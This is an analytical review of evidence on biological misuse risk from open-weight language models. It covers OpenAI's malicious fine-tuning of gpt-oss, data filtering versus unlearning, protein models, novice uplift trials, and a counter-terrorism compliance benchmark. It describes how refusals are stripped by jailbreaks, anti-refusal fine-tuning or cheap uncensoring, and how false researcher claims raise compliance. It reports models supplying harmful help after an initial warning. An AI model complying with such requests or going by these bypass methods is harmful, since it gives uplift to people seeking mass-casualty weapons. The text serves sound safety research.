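OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little biological risk, because on most of the biology tests at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. This is an argument about marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as how much a release raises or lowers a risk relative to existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies.

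One objection is that the comparison was unequal. OpenAI retrained its own model and gave it a browser, but tested the open-weight rivals without such training and mostly without web access. It got past the rivals' refusals with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into complying. Wallace and colleagues admit that they underestimated the rivals' worst-case abilities. They reply that most of the differences favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that still matches it must be at least as capable. They also say they lacked the capacity to retrain every model.

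The reply is sound about marginal risk. If retraining would also have improved Kimi K2, then gpt-oss added even less to what attackers already had. But the reply depends on the rival models being dangerous too, so it is no reason to think the total risk from open-weight models is low.

Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. The larger gpt-oss runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, too many to fit on one. A model that doesn't raise the best available score could still let many more people run a model that scores that well. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how easy models are to use or train further. This is a more serious gap in their argument than comparing against rival models that had no further training.

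#### Who judged the results

OpenAI trained the model, designed many of the tests and decided that the results permitted a release, but it asked for outside criticism of its methods from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and the AI evaluation organisation METR. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent.

METR (2025) published its own account of the review. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit the account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR examined how OpenAI had tested the model and did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights.

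Even this narrow review led OpenAI to change its tests. METR pointed out how much depended on ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time on which o3 had not already beaten the experts. METR asked for extra checks, and OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated performance. OpenAI corrected the test, reran the models and added TroubleshootingBench as a second test of the same skill. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA because it represents real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it was the only established test in the set that measured whether a model could detect errors.

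METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores that would lead it to rate a model "High". OpenAI answered that it makes such decisions holistically, also considering likely threats and available safeguards. It later added that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see that the retrained model was worse than experts at finding mistakes, but cannot check whether OpenAI had planned to treat that as the deciding evidence.

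#### How powerful an attacker to assume

A seven-figure budget is far more than a hobbyist needs to uncensor a model, and few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. In those respects the study probably overestimates what most people could do with gpt-oss.

In other respects, the test may underestimate the danger. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was fairly small and incomplete and their tools were basic. They also did no further pretraining, although they say that using it to restore the hazardous text OpenAI had filtered out might help more than reinforcement learning did. A released model remains available as training methods improve and become cheaper, so the 2025 test could not establish what someone with the same budget would achieve later.

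OpenAI also left richer actors out of its threat model. It gives no detailed reason, but presumably an organisation able to build a comparable model from scratch would have little need of gpt-oss. METR describes a case that this reasoning doesn't cover, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and publishes the result. Wallace and colleagues themselves recognise that training a model in ordinary science can also give it dangerous skills. Other people could then build on the published model and cheaply remove any remaining refusals.

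In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make a related point about deliberate misuse. An ordinary user cannot retrain a very large model, but one well-resourced group can strip its safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone else. The budget that matters is therefore the largest one available to anyone who might publish a retrained model, rather than the typical attacker's.

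#### Small steps from one release to the next

Suppose five developers release open-weight models one after another, each scoring 3 points higher on a test of dangerous biology than the best model already available. Each developer could truthfully say that its own release added little, but together the five releases would have raised the best available score by 15 points.

Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the accumulated gains call for a stricter limit on releases. General scientific ability in open-weight models has clearly risen since OpenAI's study. The larger gpt-oss model scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond, while the six open-weight models listed in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) scored between 87% and 91%. The two companies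 may have run the test differently, and it does not measure dangerous biology.

The evidence supports OpenAI's narrow claim that gpt-oss was not much more capable in biology than the open-weight models available in August 2025. It does not show that gpt-oss was harmless, and the finding cannot be extended to stronger models that nobody has retrained and tested in the same way.

### Tests of altered models since gpt-oss

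Few developers had published such tests by late 2025. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of that year's most downloaded families of open-weight language models, each from a different organisation. As of October 2025, only the developer of gpt-oss had reported testing altered versions. Other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

Thinking Machines published a partly comparable test in July 2026, when it released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. It trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity risks. Thinking Machines reports that these versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. FAR.AI also tested Inkling for dangerous abilities before its release and found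 nothing that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines gives no biology scores for the altered models, so readers cannot see how close the comparison was. It also describes no training in biology, so its test corresponds to OpenAI's anti-refusal version, not the version trained in biology. It uses "uplift" to mean performance on tests, and did not measure whether people achieved more with the model's help. Like OpenAI's, its conclusion is about marginal risk, so it can miss the risk that builds up over many releases that each add a little.

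Meta did no malicious fine-tuning when it evaluated Code World Model, a coding model with 32 billion parameters. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, dated May 2026, Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is reasonable for most individual users, but they can download any of thousands of models that others have already altered. Meta compared Code World Model with three other open-weight models, again without retraining any of them, and found that it generally performed at or below their level in biology. Meta says it intends to explore malicious fine-tuning in future evaluations.

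Expectations appear to be changing. Tse and colleagues, from Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, wrote in November 2026 that developers should treat worst-case tests after adversarial training as necessary before an open-weight release. They recommend judging a model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it, with lighter checks for models well below the frontier. The documentation for Z.ai's own GLM-4.5, one of the ten families that Casper and colleagues examined, had not mentioned any such test.

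Z.ai released its later model GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues do not say whether those evaluations included a retrained version of the model.

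## What happens when the knowledge was kept out of the model?

If refusals only hide knowledge, a model that never learned dangerous biology should have little to reveal even when it doesn't refuse. Researchers can test this with data filtering, or removing text on a subject before pretraining. They train one model on the full text and another on the filtered text, then compare what the two know. The ablation experiments instead changed a model's willingness to answer and left its training data alone.

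### Models trained without dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues ran this experiment with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more worked questions. To decide what to leave out, they had an AI model pick a blocklist of 6,178 specialised terms from about 15,000 papers on topics close to dangerous biology.

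The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the web documents and 9% of those in the later stage. The weak filter did the same for the web documents, but in the later stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it labeled harmless. Even the most thorough filtering tested added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

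| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, easily guessed questions removed | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, answers scored one at a time | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the full WMDP-Bio test, both filtered models scored below the 46% you get by always choosing the longest answer. When the models could not compare the answer options, they did about as well as blind guessing. Their scores on general tests barely fell. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

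O'Brien and colleagues gave these models no safety training, so learned refusals cannot explain the low scores. The models scored low because they lacked the knowledge needed to answer, as the first claim predicts.

Another test by O'Brien and colleagues gives some idea of what ablation would reveal, because it also changes a model's internal activity without giving it anything to read. They searched for disturbances to this activity that would make the models answer 32 biology questions correctly, then tried the same disturbances on other questions. The filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but the method did not work when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The researchers suspect that the disturbances brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, the filtered models had little hidden knowledge of biology.

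But the filter had little knowledge to remove. The unfiltered model scored about 15% on the hardest version of the test after correction for guessing. On the full test it scored 53%, while Llama-3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 72%. The experiment also can't show how well filtering would work in a model the size of Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters as these models.

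The filter was also crude. Its blocklist contained terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics", and in one check only 44% of the documents it flagged contained the material the researchers wanted to remove. A developer who used it on a commercial model would also remove a lot of legitimate biology from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues think better classifiers could fix this.

### Why unlearning is different

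Unlearning tries to suppress knowledge that a model has already acquired. One common method, RMU, retrains the model so that hazardous text produces scrambled internal activity, while its activity on other text stays the same. Circuit breaking works in a similar way. Both can lower a model's score on hazardous questions to about the level of guessing, so unlearning can look as good as filtering, or better, before anyone tampers with the model.

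O'Brien and colleagues showed the difference by training both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the circuit-broken models' biology scores rose again. The articles had nothing to do with dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The filtered models' scores did not change.

Producers of uncensored models often train them on general conversations. This training could accidentally restore knowledge that a developer had tried to unlearn, but not knowledge that the model never had.

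Apparent success before retraining may even be a bad sign. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained models that had undergone various unlearning methods, using the same budget for each. On three of the four models tested, the methods that had seemed most successful beforehand allowed the most knowledge to return. In the most extreme case, a model treated with RMU started close to chance on the questions it was supposed to have forgotten and regained 28 percentage points.

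Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models do not store knowledge in separate pieces that someone could remove after training. On this view, unlearning resembles refusal training because both make knowledge harder to access but leave it in the model.

#### Filtering out facts and filtering out behaviour

Filtering is much less effective against a model's general tendency to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues also examined two small chat models made by other researchers, one of them trained on text with toxic and harmful material removed. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply, and it was easier to manipulate with a few examples of compliance in the prompt.

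O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how much exact information each behaviour needs. A correct answer about virology depends on particular facts found in a small share of the training documents, while agreeing to a request or writing an insult doesn't depend on any particular document. This is a hypothesis based on a few small models, but it fits the other evidence that willingness and knowledge are separate. A developer who wants a model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and also refuses to help with dangerous biology would need both filtering and refusal training. The two seem compatible, since Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

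### Putting the knowledge back

Someone who has the weights can still teach a filtered model what it missed. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by training their models on 24,453 scientific papers about the filtered topics. The training made two passes through the papers, totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training better than the unlearned ones in every comparison but one. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

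Restoring the missing biology takes far more training than the 51 examples that ended most of Llama-3.1 8B's refusals, so nobody would do it by accident while uncensoring a model that way.

The financial barrier is low. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such training run would cost about $50 in computing, and that an attacker could reverse the filter for less than $100. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

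Text suitable for retraining may cost much more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, but that sum includes subjects other than biology. They suppose that a collection for retraining might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless papers in their experiment. But only one group would have to pay, if it were willing to publish the result.

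A higher test score after retraining may overstate what a model has learned. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the papers so that the advanced biology in them was false, then trained filtered models on the false versions. They expected this to make the models harder to retrain, but it often raised the models' WMDP-Bio scores. Since the models could not have learned correct answers from false papers, they had probably become better at guessing from biological vocabulary.

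*SHRED* (2026), a study of unlearning, suggests that a score that stays low can overstate resistance. It argues that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge missing from the accompanying collection of papers. Training on those papers could not restore answers they don't contain, however weak the safeguard. The evidence that this applies to biology is thin, because 93% of the correct answers in WMDP-Bio share at least one long word with the collection. *SHRED* reports that many such matches are coincidental, but a word search can't show how many.

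### Knowledge supplied by documents and searches

A filtered model can use biology that it reads after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions with an AI model's help, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when they received the summary along with the question. Filtering had not affected their ability to read and reason, which they had learned from the rest of their training data.

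Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination protected the model when the researchers both retrained it and supplied the summary.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can already find the right paper may gain little from a model that repeats its contents. The experiment did not test whether a filtered model could find the papers itself. Filtering therefore limits the information a model can provide without outside documents, and is most useful against someone who has neither the documents nor the skill to find them.

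### OpenAI's partial cut

OpenAI used a milder form of filtering on gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous biosecurity text with filters it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To look for an effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had similar scores on general tests but whose biology data had not been halved. They gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training so refusals would not distort the comparison.

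The two models performed about equally well in biology. Halving the data had no visible effect, and gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would suggest.

This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because removing half the documents on a subject is very different from removing the subject. If a fact appears in ten documents and each has an even chance of being dropped, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 1,024. A fact that appears in only two documents still has a three in four chance of surviving. Most facts will appear less often in the training data, but a large model may need only a few appearances to learn them.

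The comparison is also less controlled. O'Brien and colleagues trained matching models that differed mainly in their data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many ways. If gpt-oss was slightly better at using its training data, that could have hidden a small loss of knowledge. The result is evidence that light filtering achieves little, but we can conclude almost nothing from it about thorough filtering.

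Wallace and colleagues suggested that if OpenAI's halving of the general biology text made no difference, an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. This may hold for general biology, but it is less convincing for the hazardous text that OpenAI filtered out, because the comparison was not designed to measure the effect of removing that text.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

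A more precise filter can remove more of the unwanted knowledge while preserving more knowledge of other subjects. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a page on another subject could stay in the training data without its medical sentences. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

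Filtering worked better as the models grew. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the training computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained with medical tokens removed. It needed about one-thirtieth to match a model trained with whole documents removed. In written answers to common health questions, the models with medical tokens removed were about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered one, which is evidence that filtering affects performance on more than multiple-choice tests.

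Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training models against medical knowledge during pretraining. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one reversed step on the most medical of the removed documents, training the model to give the next word a lower probability instead of a higher one.

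Each model's resistance was measured by retraining it on biomedical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took for models with about a billion parameters.

| Method | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million |
| Removing individual tokens | 0.23 million |
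| Removing documents and suppressing during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Retraining took about 20 times as long with suppression as with document filtering alone, up from 3 times in the smallest models. The models' general abilities changed little, although they got somewhat worse at ordinary biology. But every method eventually failed, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data.

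The two studies measure different things, so these numbers shouldn't be compared directly with the much larger figure of 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is far too short to teach medicine. A model that catches up that quickly has probably learned mainly how medical papers are written, along with some common vocabulary. Glarou and Jaggi's own results support this interpretation. On medical questions, the suppressed model remained worse than the filtered one even after much longer retraining, although it had long since matched the unfiltered model at predicting papers. The figures are therefore more useful for ranking the methods than for estimating what it would take to restore dangerous knowledge.

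Glarou and Jaggi also caution that their results may not extend to larger models or to truly hazardous subjects. *DETER* shows that a developer can make filtering harder to reverse, but it does not yet show that this would stop a determined attacker.

### Why protein models may behave differently

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in amino acids that researchers have hidden. Scientists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The models do not hold conversations or refuse requests, so ablation is irrelevant to them and only what they have learned matters.

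Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but just as much on other proteins. The effect of filtering therefore increased with model size, as it had in text models.

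The filter's effect was also cheap to reverse. Training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even in the largest model. Restoring that model took three to six times as much computing as restoring one with 650 million parameters, so the cost might become an obstacle in much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and for less time than its original developers had, and they think longer training would have made the filter more effective.

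The results are similar for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that a little training on some of the missing viruses quickly improved the model's predictions for their close relatives, but helped much less with more distant ones. They also found that Evo 2's internal activity contained some information about the effects of viral mutations even before retraining. After retraining, its predictions still matched laboratory measurements only loosely, and Wei and colleagues do not think the model can readily be exploited for harm.

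One likely reason for the difference from text is that proteins with a common ancestor have similar sequences, so a model that has seen some members of a family can make good guesses about the rest. By contrast, many facts in biology papers are separate experimental findings, which a text model may have to read about one by one.

The two studies also used different tests. Maiwald and colleagues counted a model as restored when its predictions were as good as the unfiltered model's, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked questions with right and wrong answers. A text model could become fluent in a subject again long before it relearned the facts.

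The supply of data may matter most. Public databases contain most of the removed proteins, already in the form a model needs. Someone attacking a text model would have to find the relevant papers among millions and judge which ones are useful. The protein models needed as many as 1.4 billion tokens to recover, more than four times the number in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, although a token of protein carries much less information than a token of text. The protein filter may have been so cheap to undo because the missing data were free, rather than because the models were especially easy to retrain. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data or to the models themselves. Their results give some reason to think that data controls could work, since the models needed examples from a viral family to predict it well.

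## How much real help have willing models given?

In one computer-based study, language models helped novices give much better answers to biology questions. The largest laboratory trial so far could not establish that models helped people finish the work. Both studies used closed models from large companies, and neither tested an ablated version. The best-known study of people using an uncensored open-weight model for a biological purpose dates from 2023, when such models were far weaker.

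### An uncensored Llama-2 in 2023

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which seventeen people pretended to be terrorists trying to obtain a historical pandemic virus. The participants ranged from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The researchers chose a virus that would be unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today.

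Each participant questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B side by side for one to three hours. One was Meta's ordinary chat model, and the other was an uncensored version that other developers had trained not to refuse, at a cost of about $200. Participants could base their next question on either model's reply and search the web for papers the models suggested.

The researchers told participants to state their harmful purpose openly, which real terrorists probably wouldn't do. The exercise was meant to simulate a future model with reliable safeguards. The ordinary Llama-2 was easy to fool, so it would behave like such a model only if every request was plainly malicious.

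The ordinary model almost always refused these requests, and the uncensored one almost always tried to answer. All but one participant found the uncensored model much more helpful. Nobody gathered all the information needed, although one came very close. Participants lost a lot of time because both models invented facts and citations.

Two findings from Gopal and colleagues support the claim that removing refusals adds no knowledge. The ordinary model could provide the same information once someone had laboriously got past its refusals. About $20 worth of further training on virology papers also did not noticeably improve the uncensored model's accuracy.

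#### The missing control group

The exercise had no group that used only the internet, so it cannot show whether either model was more useful than a search engine. It also cannot show how much further the uncensored model got people, because no one used just one of the two models.

Whenever participants missed an important piece of information, the researchers, who already knew what to ask, also asked the uncensored model for it themselves. They report that it could always provide it. In their own tests, the model could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its false answers. Critics pointed out that a user with that much expertise would hardly need the model.

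Critics also objected that the information was already public, as the paper says, and that reading instructions does not give a person the skill to carry them out. The authors replied that they had never claimed Llama-2 was better than a search engine, and one of them was openly unsure whether it was. They were concerned about future models, which they expected to make fewer mistakes and explain difficult material more simply. They also argued that someone using a model can quickly become convinced that a plan is feasible, which might lead more people to try.

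One critic responded that a small, uncontrolled study of a weak model is poor support for a prediction about strong ones. That seems right about uplift. The study is better evidence about willingness, because people got answers from an uncensored model that the original refused to give. Later experiments have confirmed that refusals are just as easy to remove from much stronger models, but researchers have to test those models to measure how much their answers help.

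Two controlled studies of planning followed in 2024. RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model, but its participants used ordinary public models, which refused some requests. OpenAI gave some biologists with doctorates a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. Their answers were 0.88 points more accurate on a ten-point scale than those of biologists without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's greater willingness may not explain the slightly better result, because the two studies also differed in their models, tasks and participants.

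### Novices answering biology questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months, these ten answered many written questions, alternating between tasks with and without language models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one long coding task, either with models or without.

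All participants could use the internet. Those in the model condition could also use several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare the models' answers. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through. Participants had 90 minutes to 13 hours, depending on the task.

Across eight sets of tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. A 5% chance of success means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, a chance of roughly 18%. Starting from 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to accuracies of about 12% to 27%.

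The starting figure is low partly because many questions gave credit only for selecting every true statement from a list. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
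| A biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | not tested |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | not tested |

Novices with models scored higher than experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts also answered. The comparison favored the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while experts had only 15 to 30. On the other set, which covered molecular biology techniques, experts averaged 32.5% and novices 25.3%.

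The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On those molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices using them. Some participants may have trusted the models too little, or failed to tell which of several conflicting answers was right. Even when participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. A model's test score can therefore be a poor guide to what a novice will achieve with it.

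#### No gain when people already had the key paper

Models made no significant difference on the long virology task. All participants received the paper describing the required method before they started, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they therefore had to read the right source rather than search for it. If so, models may have helped on other tasks mainly by finding and selecting information, and that help is of little use to someone who already has the information. The evidence is limited because it comes from one task with about 15 participants.

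#### What the safeguards did

The rise from 5% to 17% came from access to ordinary models with their safeguards in place, so it doesn't show how much more uncensored models would help.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure comes from an AI model that read the participants' notes and marked any complaint about refusals, not from a survey question, so someone who met a refusal and did not mention it would count as having had no difficulty. The percentage corresponds to 69 out of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, so the analysis probably counted some people more than once.

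Even so, refusals do not seem to have hindered most of this work. Participants were asking for help with test questions and had no reason to mention a harmful purpose. Removing refusals could have made little difference on questions that ordinary models already answered, but it might have made more on the long virology task. When the researchers gave that task to four models working without a human, two of them refused most or all of it.

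### Novices in a laboratory

Written answers are only part of biological work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of whether language models help beginners in a physical laboratory. Earlier public studies of hands-on work were short or had at most ten participants.

The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. An independent statistician randomly split 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, into two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not language models, and the 77 in the other could use both. All participants worked in four-hour sessions, five days a week for eight weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

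There were five tasks:

- measuring out small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive and growing
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring an amount of RNA

Together, the tasks imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used unrelated, harmless materials and produced nothing dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and choose the right supplies from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

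#### Few people finished in either group

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed all three of the middle tasks. Only nine did.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three middle tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | about 0.97 to 1.60 |
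| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 | about 1.02 to 1.60 |
| Estimate for a typical task | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

A ratio above 1 favours the group with models. The intervals for cell culture are approximations from the published counts.

The result on the main measure is too uncertain to show that models were useless. It is compatible with a large reduction in success and with an increase of more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but far fewer did. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

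The evidence of a benefit is better for cell culture. People with models succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. They also had a higher success rate. That difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance when the researchers counted everyone, and met it when they excluded the 25 people who had dropped out or missed too many sessions. The researchers tested only for improvement, which makes the standard easier to meet than testing for a difference in either direction.

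The estimate of 1.42 for a typical task comes from a statistical model that combines all five tasks. The researchers added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that language models help and suggests that they are unlikely to raise success by more than about 2.6 times.

People with models also got further through the procedures. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached each step except the final one in assembling DNA. So models seem to have helped people start and make progress, though the trial could not show that more of them finished. Some might have finished with more time, but the trial cannot establish that.

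#### Which models, and how willing they were

Participants could choose among all the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, the Gemini 2.5 series and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in August, near the end of the trial.

Hong and colleagues say that the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters around hosted models. Running without these filters does not remove a model's trained refusals. But those refusals probably interfered little, because the tasks used harmless materials and nobody had to ask for anything malicious. In that sense the trial comes close to testing willing models, even though none of them was uncensored.

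The participants' main difficulty was the quality of the models' help. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for the DNA task they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. People with models ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement or what a healthy cell looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

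Some participants may not have known how to use a model effectively. Although all had received four hours of training, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis. But those who used models more did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have been enough to improve results.

#### Why the two results differ

Models made novices about 3.5 times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but the best estimate for a typical laboratory task is an improvement of about 1.4 times. The difference is more likely to come from the tasks than from better models, because both studies used many of the same models. A laboratory task requires manual skill and many correct decisions, not just an answer to a written question. Hong and colleagues add that experts write most test questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not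 recognise a wrong reply.

The trial also made some things easier than they would be in reality. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants did not have to connect the tasks into one project. Even participants who finished all three middle tasks did not show that they could set up a laboratory or complete such a project alone.

The trial is also out of date, because it used models from mid-2025 and models have become much more capable since then. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so those of late 2026 have probably caught up with the models in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, because better models, more skilled users and easier tools could all increase the benefit.

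### Willing answers to terrorist requests

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published the pilot of its counter-terrorism benchmark in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The requests covered 26 kinds of terrorist misuse, and only a small part concerned biological weapons. The testers sent each request once, asked no follow-up questions and did not try to trick the models.

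Two of the 27 models were uncensored versions that anyone could download, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all the models, 15% of responses began with a warning or refusal but then supplied what the user had asked for.

The testers also varied the stated reason for a request while keeping its technical content the same. Models complied 17% of the time when the user announced a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Someone willing to lie can therefore get part of the extra compliance of an uncensored model without using one. Similarly, one participant in the 2023 exercise got the ordinary Llama-2 to answer by inventing a respectable purpose.

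#### Why compliance is not uplift

A model with a high compliance rate may still give little useful help. Suppose one model answers all of 100 dangerous requests, but only 10 answers are correct and only 2 contain anything that a web search would not have found as easily. Another model answers only 42 of the 100, but 30 answers are correct and 10 improve on a search. The second model gives five times as many answers that could provide uplift, though even these provide none if the user cannot understand them or carry them out.

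In the pilot, testers counted how often models complied and also tried to measure how much the answers helped. For each request, they used software to run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much the model's answer added. About a third of all responses gave meaningful help by this standard. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online, and nine produced accurate instructions that someone could act on.

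These figures are more informative than the compliance rate, but they come from comparing two texts that nobody tried to use. A weak search would also make the model's answer look better than it was. The organisation's example of accurate instructions concerns explosives, so the figures do not show how many models gave comparable help with biology.

#### The larger test in October

Tech Against Terrorism later expanded the benchmark to more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

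That standard is strict, which is reasonable where one answer might do great harm, but it makes the failure rate hard to interpret. A model with a 1-in-200 chance of giving such an answer on each attempt would have about a 63% chance of failing a test with 200 attempts. The proportion of models that fail therefore does not show how often models comply or how much they help.

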